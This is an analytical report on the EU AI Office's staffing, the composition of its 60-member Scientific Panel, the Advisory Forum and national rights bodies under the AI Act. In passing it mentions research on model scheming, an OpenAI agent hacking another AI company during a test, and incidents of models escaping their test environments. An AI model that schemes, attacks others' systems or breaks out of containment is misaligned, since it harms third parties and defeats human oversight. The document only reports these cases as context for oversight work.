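The Office grew more slowly than the Commission planned. In May 2024 the Law Society of Ireland reported that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June. In the December 2024 notice, the European Commission expected the Office to have about 140 by the end of 2025. Kroet reported that it had about 100 in May 2025, and by autumn it had more than 125.

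In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that she was answering a question from a member of the European Parliament. She said that more than 40 of the staff worked in the AI Safety unit and that most of those had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". This is the only official description of the unit's expertise. It fits the emphasis of the job notices, but the question was about Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had worried governments, so her answer would naturally stress cybersecurity.

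Other counts of A.3's staff are slightly lower. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 in late July, and tportal reported 37. Some staff could have left, or these counts could exclude assistants or seconded staff.

The Commission has not published a separate staff figure for A.2, but one can be estimated. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reported on 1 August that A.2 and A.3 together employed 71 people. If A.3 had 36 or 37, A.2 had about 35. If A.3 had more than 40, A.2 had 30 or fewer. The two units make up about half of the Office.

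The two enforcement units are roughly equal in size, or A.3 is somewhat larger. Their sizes don't show how the Commission divides its effort between systemic risk and fundamental rights, because A.2 also has to help 27 countries apply the Act, write guidelines, follow technical standards and deal with product safety. Some of its lawyers probably work on general-purpose models too. The number of people who spend most of their time on discrimination, privacy or fair trial could therefore be far below 35.

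### What limited the hiring

Most of the posts were for contract agents, who are temporary staff, and the conditions explain some of the delay. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. For the legal officer post in A.2, the Commission also set a nine-month probation period. Someone leaving a permanent job would take a real risk, and even an investigator who did well would have to leave after six years or find another kind of post.

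Applicants must be citizens of an EU country and know two of the EU's official languages, one of them thoroughly. The citizenship rule excludes most American, British, Indian and Chinese researchers, however long they have lived in Europe. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a technology think tank, told Transformer that Europe has few AI experts of its own and that many of them move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. EU rules allow exceptions to the citizenship requirement, as the Commission pointed out in the Scott Morton affair, but the AI Office's calls for contract agents offered none.

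There may also be pressure to balance nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, told Transformer that he knew of no fixed rule and thought an unspoken political wish was more likely. In 2026 the European Commission fairly openly encouraged applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but said it would recruit on merit and reserve no posts. That shouldn't exclude anyone, though it might slow a decision between two good candidates.

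The AI Office pays well by most standards but poorly for the AI industry. For jobs in the March 2024 call, artificialintelligenceact.eu estimated take-home pay of about €4,180 a month for someone with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner, and €6,170 for someone with more than five years' experience and two small children. Transformer found that later notices offered lightly taxed salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Baneth added that the Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard to offer more to someone it badly wants.

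The procedure is slow as well. Candidates register in a central EU database, and those whose profiles match may have to sit multiple-choice tests before or after an interview. The March 2024 call closed on the 27th, and interviews were likely to run from late spring until autumn. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy work at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The 2026 call, for jobs starting in 2027, closed on 8 September.

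These obstacles probably deter machine-learning engineers more than rights specialists. An engineer gives up far more pay by joining the Commission than a discrimination lawyer at a charity or a national equality body probably would. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who has worked on the Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector. If the Office has few rights specialists, pay is unlikely to be the main reason. Citizenship may also be a smaller barrier for them, since most people who practise EU law are European.

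### Comparison with the UK institute

Critics have often compared the Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which started a year earlier, in 2023. Transformer reported that in August 2025 the institute employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, while the Office had just over 125 employees. The institute also started with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, reported for the Office.

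Several of the obstacles in Brussels are weaker in London. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and pay above the usual civil service rates. Its founders set it up to avoid much of the government's normal bureaucracy. Its senior recruits include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

The Office has since grown to about 145 people, according to a Commission official quoted in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an August 2026 article in Swedish in Dagens PS. That is still well below the institute's size a year earlier. The institute's 90 technical staff are more closely comparable to the roughly 36 to 40 people in A.3, though not all of those are technical.

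The institute also has no law to enforce, so it doesn't need staff to run investigations, answer complaints or defend fines in court. Uuk told Transformer that many of its people may work only on advanced models. The comparison therefore shows how far the Office lags in testing such models. It doesn't show how many people the Office needs for fundamental rights, because the institute doesn't do that work.

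### Is the Office understaffed?

Outside estimates of how many staff the Office needs are much higher than the number it has. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German MEP, argued that A.2 and A.3 alone should have at least 200 people, according to Transformer. An opinion piece in the European Business Review that month called for more than 200 by the end of 2025, noting that Virkkunen had promised 200 staff to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

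Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* added that the platform team had an advantage beyond its size, because it could draw on years of experience enforcing competition law. It also cited a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech website, reported that eight safety think tanks asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter in September 2026.

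These figures are judgements, and nobody has enforced a law like this before. Still, 160 is more than four times the current size of A.3. Even if the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, A.2 and A.3 will together have about 111 people, a little over half of what Voss wanted.

The Commission responds that it already has technical expertise and is hiring more. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told Parliament that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports her department, and that from August 2026 companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access to their models. Compulsory access helps a small team because companies must hand over documents that officials would otherwise have to reconstruct, but officials still have to read them.

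In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Office wanted 53 more people, partly to enforce the Act against the AI systems that the Omnibus would transfer to it. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Office planned to add 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may well be the same posts as the 40 or so in the July call. If so, the new staff would arrive months after the Office's powers over models began.

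Most of the criticism concerns the supervision of powerful models. The Pour Demain figure covers only that work, and the September letter was written by people who work on AI safety. Hiring to fill the gap they describe would enlarge A.3, but it would not add anyone who knows discrimination law unless the Commission chose such people.

In Dagens PS, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, urged the Commission not to put all its supervisory resources into cybersecurity and loss of control, but to cover the whole range of risks regardless of the headlines. She was speaking after an OpenAI agent hacked another AI company during a test, when the pressure to concentrate on such incidents was high.

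The European Commission said it would assign recruits for the 2027 posts to A.2 or A.3 according to their strengths and the Office's changing needs, and it set no number for either unit. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel them.

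## How the Scientific Panel was composed

The AI Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 to advise on general-purpose models and warn the Office about dangerous ones. By a rough count, specialists in the safety of advanced AI outnumber specialists in ethics and law by about three to one. The panel's legal task explains much of this imbalance, but the Commission's rules also called for expertise in fundamental rights.

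### Rules for choosing members

Most of the panel's tasks under Article 68 of the AI Act concern general-purpose models. The panel warns the Office of systemic risks, helps develop tests and benchmarks, and advises on which models count as having systemic risk. It also helps national market surveillance authorities when they ask, so it could be asked about a difficult case involving an employer's ranking tool. Under the same article, members must "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" in this work, and each must publish a declaration of interests.

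*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, adopted on 7 March 2025, sets out the detailed rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They need up-to-date scientific, technical or sociotechnical expertise, "including expertise pertaining to applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality, as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" let the Commission decide how many rights specialists to appoint, and it could argue for very few.

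The Commission must also appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each EU member state. The same limits apply to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). The Commission can leave a country out if no applicant from there meets the criteria, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. At least four-fifths of members must be nationals of these 30 countries, so a panel of 60 can include at most 12 people from elsewhere.

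In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025) writes that the member states, which had to approve the regulation, pressed the Commission to include the quotas. Zenner worked on the AI Act negotiations and runs the office of Axel Voss, the German MEP who wanted 200 people in the two enforcement units.

The Commission must also aim for gender balance "to the extent possible". If two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. Qualified applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace a member who leaves. A replacement should, as far as possible, preserve the panel's mix of expertise, nationality and gender.

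During their term, members can't work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Past jobs don't disqualify anyone, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Applicants had to declare jobs, consultancy work and advisory roles from the previous five years, along with research funding that went to them or their institution.

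The rule is less clear about experts whose employer has a contract with an AI company. Apollo Research, a nonprofit co-founded by panel member Marius Hobbhahn, has tested OpenAI's models before their release. Groups like it often need a company's cooperation to see a model early, so a very strict reading would exclude some of the people who know most about testing, while a loose one would let companies' partners advise on those companies' models. The Commission has to judge each case from the declarations, which the public can also read.

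### The 2025 call for applicants

The European Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and closed them on 14 September. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific impact in research on AI or its effects.

The criteria were in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The Commission copied the regulation's wording on expertise almost exactly, but left out the phrase about applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality. It explained that the rules for general-purpose models were about to apply, and that it therefore wanted expertise on such models. Candidates had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

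1. Evaluating general-purpose models, for instance through benchmarks, red teaming, fundamental rights assessments, economic analysis and forecasting.
2. Methods of risk assessment, such as modelling how a risk could arise, or building a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.
3. Technical ways to reduce risks, such as filters, safety training and watermarks, along with companies' procedures for managing risk.
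4. Systemic risks from misuse and deployment, including weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control, discrimination and fairness, and risks to health, security, fundamental rights and society.
5. Cyberattacks carried out with the help of general-purpose models.
6. The security of AI companies themselves, for example against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
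7. Emergent systemic risks, such as deceptive behaviour, self-replication and AI systems that improve themselves.
8. Measuring the computation that goes into training a model.

Fundamental rights appear in the first and fourth areas, each time within a longer list. Two areas cover only cybersecurity, and loss of control is listed in both the fourth and the seventh. Researchers on discrimination and experts on nerve agents could both apply under the fourth area. The Commission set no minimum number of members for any area or item, so it was free to choose the mix of expertise. The 2026 job notice for risk-area specialists left it the same freedom.

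The missing phrase probably made little legal difference, because the regulation still bound the Commission, but it may have affected who applied. An equality lawyer would have read a good deal about red teaming and stolen model weights in the call, and might have concluded that the Commission wanted people with other expertise.

Zenner reported that hundreds of people applied. A breakdown of the applicants by field would show whether few rights specialists applied or the Commission rejected those who did. It could also show whether those specialists had weaker scientific records than the safety researchers.

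### Nationalities of the 60 members

The Commission announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026, the same day it appointed the Advisory Forum. This was eight and a half months after applications closed and two months before the Commission's powers over model providers began. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) described the members as having experience in "frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact". Expertise in rights would presumably fall under societal impact.

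The list on the European Commission's page about the panel meets the nationality rules. It has 47 EU nationals, one Norwegian and one Icelander, which makes 49 people from the EU or EEA, one more than the minimum. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel:

- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each.
- Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania have two each.
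- The other 14 have one each.

Liechtenstein has none, which the rules allow if nobody suitable applied.

Of the other 11 members, two each come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Switzerland is in this group because it never joined the EEA, though Zenner included it among the countries that share the 80% quota.

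Nationality is a fairly poor guide to where members work. Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI* points out that only one of the three Italians, Walter Quattrociocchi, lives and works in Italy. Alessandro Abate is at Oxford and Lorenzo Pacchiardi is at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge announced that three members belong to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and that two more used to. Those five fill places for Ireland, Italy, Spain, Austria and Finland, but their outlooks are probably less diverse than their nationalities suggest.

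Some panel members affiliated with EU institutions count as non-European. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, announced the appointment of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin. The Commission lists them as Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese, so they take up three of the 12 places open to the rest of the world.

The Commission's list doesn't state members' gender, and first names in more than 20 languages are too uncertain a guide for a reliable count.

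The membership seems to have been stable during the panel's first months. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*, which reproduced the list when the Commission published it, has 59 of the 60 names that were on the Commission's page in November. The article also gives the total as 60, so the missing name, that of the Australian biosecurity expert Cassidy Nelson, was probably left out by mistake.

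### Members' main fields

Sorting the members by field requires some judgement. Each member is counted in one group, according to the subject of most of their best-known work before the appointment. The first group consists of researchers, including policy specialists, who study what the most capable models can do, how they could cause harm and how to control or govern them. The counts are an outside estimate based on members' employers and publications, not the biographies in the Commission's file, and some members may well describe themselves differently.

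| Main field | Number | Range | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and evaluation of advanced AI | 23 | 20–30 | Abbas, Abdelnabi, Anderljung, Andriushchenko, Bengio, Brundage, Chen, David, Gleave, Hernández-Orallo, Hilton, Hobbhahn, Lukošiūtė, Mazeika, Moës, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Pacchiardi, Paleka, Samwald, Schoots, Stix, Wijk, Wisakanto |
| Mainstream machine learning and engineering | 17 | 11–21 | Abate, Boeva, Budinská, Cygert, de Rijke, Del Ser, Fritz, Gómez-Pérez, Heintz, Jin, Mayrink Verdun, Menelaou, Nowaková, Saattrup Smart, Tuyls, Vieru, Zelinka |
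| Ethics and law | 7 | 4–11 | Castets-Renard, Chatila, Finck, Gové, Herbosch, Radu, Simon |
| Security and biosecurity | 4 | 4–9 | Lenders, Mouratidis, Nelson, Pannu |
| Other or unclear | 9 | 5–11 | Growiec, Leoste, Mattila, Mogensen, Mykhailiuk, Nikiforova, Quattrociocchi, Stojmenova Duh, Wac |

Many in the safety group come from small nonprofits that test advanced models or study how to control them. Hobbhahn's Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which finds weaknesses in models and researches how to make them more robust. Hjalmar Wijk and Michael Chen come from METR, which measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can finish on their own. Yoshua Bengio, the best known of the group, helped invent modern machine learning and now works mainly on its dangers.

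The ethics and law group is smaller and more academic. Céline Castets-Renard is a law professor who studies the regulation of digital technology, and Michèle Finck and Maarten Herbosch also work on law and AI. Judith Simon is a philosopher who specialises in the ethics of information technology. Members of this group could explain what counts as unlawful discrimination, or why a biased score might be unfair even when it is accurate on average.

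The range in the table comes from 14 members who could reasonably go into a different group, and two whom this count couldn't place:

- Abdelnabi and Kamilė Lukošiūtė could move from safety to security, because they work on attacks that involve language models. Matthias Samwald could move from safety to machine learning, because much of his research applies AI to medicine.
- Abate, Jin, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Dan Saattrup Smart could move from machine learning to safety and evaluation. Mario Fritz could move to security and Fredrik Heintz to ethics.
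- Raja Chatila is a roboticist who turned to ethics, so he could count as an engineer. Jean Gové and Roxana Radu could move from ethics and law to the last group.
- Jakub Growiec is an economist who has written about the risks of very powerful AI, so he could join the safety group. Halldóra Mogensen, a former member of Iceland's parliament, could join ethics and law.
- Merja Mattila and Julia Mykhailiuk could belong to any group.

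Safety specialists would outnumber specialists in ethics and law by 20 to 11 even if every doubtful case were classified to narrow the gap, and by 30 to 4 if every one were classified to widen it.

The imbalance is largest among the 11 members from outside the EU and EEA. Seven are in the safety group and three work on security or biosecurity. The other, Jin, is a machine-learning researcher whose work overlaps with safety. None is in ethics and law. The Commission had the most freedom in filling these seats because no country had a claim to them, and it chose kinds of experts that are scarce in Europe. Of the 49 members from the EU and EEA, 16 are in safety and 16 in mainstream machine learning.

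Counting members by main field misses some of their knowledge of rights. A machine-learning researcher may know a great deal about measuring bias, and some safety researchers have studied it. Quattrociocchi has studied disinformation and polarisation for years, and both affect democratic rights. He told Key4biz that the main challenge is to measure whether an AI system is reliable enough for the particular task people delegate to it. That is also a sensible way to examine a tool that ranks job applicants.

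### What the panel can do

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. As artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's implementing regulation sets out the steps:

1. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, without a request from the Office.
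2. A simple majority of all members, 31 out of 60, has to vote for it.
3. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, and can ask for more information, in which case the alert counts as complete only once the information arrives.
4. The Office then closes the alert or uses its powers over the provider. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.
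5. If the Office acts, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

The panel could, at least on paper, issue an alert about discrimination. The first ground for an alert refers to a risk at EU level and doesn't mention high-impact capabilities, so the panel might not have to prove that only the most capable models cause the problem before alerting the Office to a biased model. But in its 2025 call the Commission described these alerts as warnings of systemic risk. A provider would probably insist on that narrower reading, and the Office would still have to show a systemic risk before it could enforce the duties in Article 55.

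The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a model's provider. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, must make the request with the authorisation of at least 20 members, a third of the panel. The rapporteur must show that the task can't go ahead without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office decides within two weeks. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task can see the material.

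If one of the panel's lawyers suspected that a widely used chatbot marks down CVs with foreign names, she could test the public version herself with pairs of CVs, write up the results and ask her colleagues to vote for an alert. She would have to persuade 30 of them, and even on the widest count of the ethics and law group, at least 20 would have to come from outside it. To see the company's own test results, she would need to be the rapporteur for a task, win the support of 19 colleagues and get the Office's agreement. The safety group has just enough members to authorise such a request alone, but not enough to pass an alert.

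The number of members from each discipline matters less for how the panel votes than for who thinks of raising an issue and who has time to pursue it. Members won't necessarily vote by discipline, and a safety researcher can recognise good evidence of bias. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so a member who prepares an alert on her own initiative works unpaid. This is easier for someone whose employer already tests advanced models, because the alert might grow out of her job. A law professor would more likely have to prepare it in her spare time.

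Hearings are easier to arrange, because the chair can ask the secretariat to organise one if at least three members want to hear evidence from outsiders. The hearing's conclusions must be public. The ethics and law group could use hearings to bring in equality bodies or people disadvantaged by biased software, but it could not force the panel to act on what they say.

Much of the panel's work will depend on the AI Office. The Office provides the panel's secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Commission chooses members for particular tasks after consulting the chair. The Office also decides whether to pass on requests for help from national authorities, weighing them against the panel's capacity. If the Office mostly requested work on cyberattacks and loss of control, the panel would mostly work on those risks, whoever its members were.

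### The chair and the first topics

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Formally, the panel recommends candidates by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the Leverhulme centre in Cambridge, and Moës has led The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Both are in the safety group.

The choice of chair is less one-sided than that suggests. In 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave published an article arguing that researchers concerned with AI's immediate harms and those concerned with its long-term risks should connect their work. That view could matter, because the Commission has to consult the chair when it assigns tasks.

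Abate's position on the panel is harder to explain. The Commission's page about the panel still listed him in early November, months after he became the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The page mentions a special meeting on loss of control held on 9 October, so the Commission had edited it after that date, and his listing may not be an oversight.

If he holds both roles, he advises the Office from inside and also sits on the independent body that advises it. The regulation bars panel members from having ties to AI companies but doesn't mention jobs at the Commission. However, Commission staff normally follow instructions from their superiors, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that panel members take instructions from nobody. The Commission could clarify this with a short statement.

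The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the areas in which members discussed their first work: evaluations, cyber risk, "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks", weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. Discrimination could come under socio-technical risks or evaluations, but the Commission didn't name it. Members also contributed questions for the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped their test environments.

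These topics reflect the news as well as the panel's expertise. That autumn, even a panel with 20 equality lawyers would probably have discussed models breaking out of their test environments. The Commission invited members to propose further topics, and their proposals will be better evidence of the panel's interests.

### Specialists or a wider mix

Zenner made the clearest public case for a specialised panel in October 2025, after applications had closed. He argued that the Commission should look for researchers with a deep understanding of general-purpose models, especially independent evaluators who had uncovered the models' capabilities and risks. In his view, "the more specialized a profile on advanced AI, the better". He wrote that earlier European expert groups had produced mixed results because their members were generalists who were too far from the technology.

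He objected to the national quotas for the same reason. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready to help Europe deal with such a new technology, and he wanted the Commission to use its right to leave countries out. He also asked for members in their twenties and thirties who would do the actual work. He wasn't very worried about ties to industry, as long as enough members had none and the group as a whole was impartial.

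The Commission gave Zenner most of what he wanted on expertise but nothing on quotas. Evaluators such as Hobbhahn, Gleave and Wijk fit his description of who should serve. Every member state has a national on the panel, and Liechtenstein is the only EEA country without one. The quotas kept out fewer specialists than he feared. Of the 14 member states with a single national on the panel, Croatia, Hungary and Ireland each have one from the safety group, and the Irish member is the chair.

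Zenner's argument concerned generalists, but a Commission that followed it strictly would have appointed very few people from ethics and law. Most scholars of discrimination don't specialise in advanced AI, and those who do tend to have built their expertise by studying particular uses, such as hiring or policing, where the harm occurs.

Most of the published reaction to the final list came from members' own institutions. ELLIS, a network of European machine-learning researchers, celebrated ten appointments, about a sixth of the panel. MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act's scientific panel* (2026) called the panel the Act's "central technical advisory body". Open criticism of the membership seems rare, so the evidence that the panel has too few rights specialists comes mainly from the list itself.

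The Commission can reasonably argue that the panel's legal job is to advise on general-purpose models, so it makes sense to staff it with people who study them. Civil society and the EU's rights agency have seats on the Advisory Forum. If the panel also tried to cover hiring law, biometric policing and credit scoring, it would have fewer people for tasks nobody else in the system can do, such as judging whether a model can build a working cyberweapon.

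That reply explains why safety specialists are the largest group, but it is less convincing as a defence of having only about seven members from ethics and law. Systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so rights are part of the panel's core task, which is why the implementing regulation mentions them. The panel may also have to help national authorities, whose cases will often be about discrimination. The Commission could have replaced some of the 17 members from mainstream machine learning and engineering with people who study bias, without losing any safety specialists, although national quotas limited its choice of replacements.

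The most useful additions would probably be people who work with both kinds of evidence, such as a computer scientist who tests language models for discrimination and knows how employers use them. Such a person would have met both the criteria of the 2025 call and Zenner's demand for specialists in advanced AI. A few current members may come close to this profile.

The Commission can't easily change the panel's mix of expertise before the first terms end in mid-2028. The panel is at its legal maximum of 60, so a new member can join only when someone leaves. If Abate gave up his seat, for example, the Commission would look on the reserve list for someone with similar expertise, probably another engineer.

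## Who speaks for fundamental rights

Most of the expertise on fundamental rights in the AI Act's system lies outside the AI Office and its Scientific Panel. Campaign groups and the EU's rights agency have seats on the Advisory Forum, national rights bodies can demand documents about AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the AI that EU institutions use themselves. The legal powers of these bodies apply mainly to finished AI systems, so they can do little more than offer advice on general-purpose models.

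### Who sits on the Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, the Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry. Members serve for two years and can serve one further term. The regulatory news service MLex reported that applicants needed AI expertise and a strong track record. These criteria suit a digital rights group with technical staff better than, say, a migrants' association whose members have lost benefits because of an algorithm.

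Another five members have permanent seats: the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The standards bodies matter for discrimination because the law presumes that a company meets the high-risk rules if it follows the official European standards. The people who write those standards will therefore largely decide how thoroughly the maker of a hiring tool has to check it for bias.

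Article 67 of the Act requires the Advisory Forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), counts 36 members from registered non-profits. ECNL, which has a seat on the Forum, objected that only a fifth of the seats went to groups that work for rights and the public interest.

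ECNL's figure doesn't show that the Commission broke the rule, because university researchers are non-commercial too. If balance meant half the seats, 51 of the other 138 would have to belong to universities or other non-commercial members. ECNL did not say how those 138 divide between companies, trade associations and academics. However, the 36 non-profits don't all specialise in discrimination or privacy. Open Future (2026), which announced its seat in June, is a think tank best known for its work on openness and shared digital resources.

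### A late start and few powers

The Commission took almost nine months to choose the members of the Advisory Forum. Applications closed in September 2025, according to CADE's *Civil society urges EU AI Office to establish Advisory Forum*, and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) reported that in April, 35 organisations and researchers signed a letter demanding a clear timeline. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, but the signatories to the letter, which ECNL (2026) published, also included the consumer organisation BEUC and the European Disability Forum. They argued that discussions about the Act were meanwhile taking place through narrower channels, often with industry.

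The delay mattered because legislators were rewriting the Act. The Forum first met, online, on 19 June (FRA, 2026), three days after Parliament had approved the Digital Omnibus, the largest change to the Act so far. The Omnibus therefore passed without any advice from the Forum. In the Commission's defence, it appointed the Scientific Panel on the same day, so it did not put the technical body first. But large companies have many other ways to reach the Commission, and ECNL describes the Forum as the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society.

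In July, ECNL noted that the Forum still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure. Its members elect the chairs and vote on the rules. If the Forum decides by majority, the non-profits will need support from academics or companies to pass any opinion.

The Forum has little power to compel anyone. The Commission must consult it when preparing requests for technical standards. Otherwise, the Forum writes opinions and recommendations when the Board or the Commission requests them, and neither body has to follow them. It can't demand a company's documents or make the Office open a case. A member with evidence that a popular chatbot gives lower scores to people with foreign names could raise it in a meeting, but would probably do better to send it to someone on the Scientific Panel.

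FRA faces the same limits. It collects data on rights across the EU and gives legal and policy advice, but it has no power to investigate companies. It holds only one of the 179 seats, though that seat is permanent, so FRA will still be there after the first campaign groups have served their two terms.

### National rights bodies and Article 77

Public authorities that enforce rights law have firmer powers under Article 77. They include data protection authorities, equality bodies that work against discrimination, and ombudsmen who look into complaints about public administration. The European Commission's *Article 77* still shows the original wording, which let such a body request any documentation kept under the Act about a listed high-risk use, such as hiring. The body only had to inform the market surveillance authority. If the documents did not settle whether somebody had broken rights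 law, the body could ask that authority to organise technical tests of the system, and the authority had to involve the body closely.

The Omnibus now requires rights bodies to send their requests for documents to the market surveillance authority, which gets the documents from the company where necessary and passes them on "without undue delay". It sets no deadline in days. It also no longer limits requests to listed high-risk uses, so a rights body can ask for any information or documentation created or maintained under the Act. The right to request tests is unchanged.

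EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists Article 77 among the safeguards that the Omnibus "weakens or complicates". "Complicates" seems more accurate. A rights body now depends on another authority's speed and priorities, but that authority must seek information from the company on its behalf, which could help a small equality body with no technical staff. The recitals confirm that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question a company directly. A data protection authority therefore loses little, because it can already demand information under privacy law, but an equality body without such powers in its own country loses more.

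The new route also brings the AI Office into some of these cases, because the Office acts as the market surveillance authority for the systems that it alone supervises, such as hiring software that a model developer builds on its own model. A national equality body investigating that software would presumably have to send its request to the Office, which would have to obtain the documents and cooperate. Such requests could become the Office's most regular contact with people who work on discrimination. It is less clear whether Article 77 covers documents about the underlying model, because the Office does not act as a market surveillance authority when it supervises models.

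Rights bodies probably can't do much with Article 77 before December 2027, when the makers of hiring tools must start documenting them. Until then, many makers will have no file to hand over.

Equality bodies began preparing early. Mittelstadt (2024) wrote them a guide, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, on behalf of Equinet, a network of 47 such bodies. The guide predates the Omnibus, so its advice on requesting documents will need an update.

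### Named everywhere, ready in few places

The AI Act required member states to name their fundamental rights bodies by 2 November 2024. Italy and Hungary still hadn't done so six months later, Kroet (2025) reported in *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act*. By June 2026, all member states had named theirs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Paolucci observed in *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act* that this deadline drew less comment than the Act's other deadlines.

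The lists vary a good deal:

- Austria included its Ombudsman Board and data protection authority, along with bodies for media supervision and election observation, according to Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*. It also invited other organisations to put themselves forward.
- Ireland named nine bodies, among them its electoral and media commissions, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU’s AI Act* (2024) reported.
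- Portugal's *List of authorities supervising the protection of fundamental rights* includes the telecoms regulator, the finance inspectorate and the National Security Office.

These bodies may all enforce some law that protects rights, but a finance inspector is unlikely to have much experience of biased software.

Member states have found it easier to name rights bodies than to designate the other authorities the Act requires. In the same June update, artificialintelligenceact.eu counted only nine states that had designated both their market surveillance authorities and their notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that assess high-risk products. Another 12 had partly done so, and six had designated neither. Since the Omnibus, rights bodies must send their requests to a market surveillance authority. Unless those six governments have acted since the update, an equality body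 in one of their states has nowhere to send a request about an ordinary employer's ranking tool.

Money is the other obstacle. FRA's *The contribution of national fundamental rights bodies* (2026) warns that these bodies often receive new tasks without the resources to carry them out, and names AI regulation as one area where their role is growing. Belgium's federal government agreed in 2025 to cut the budget of Unia, an equality body, by 25%. The Council of Europe's *Upholding equality and non-discrimination by equality bodies* describes a project in which equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal are learning to detect discrimination by AI.

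FRA did not count the people who work on AI at these bodies, so it's hard to tell how many of the bodies could handle a technical file if they received one. It found that equality bodies vary greatly in their capacity to go to court and that few members of the public know they exist, so a rejected applicant who suspects the software would first have to find the right body. FRA recommended that the EU pay for the help it requests from national rights bodies through regular grants that aren't tied to particular projects.

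### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions and also supervises their AI under the Act. If the Commission bought software to rank its own job applicants, the EDPS, not the AI Office, would supervise it. The Omnibus kept that division.

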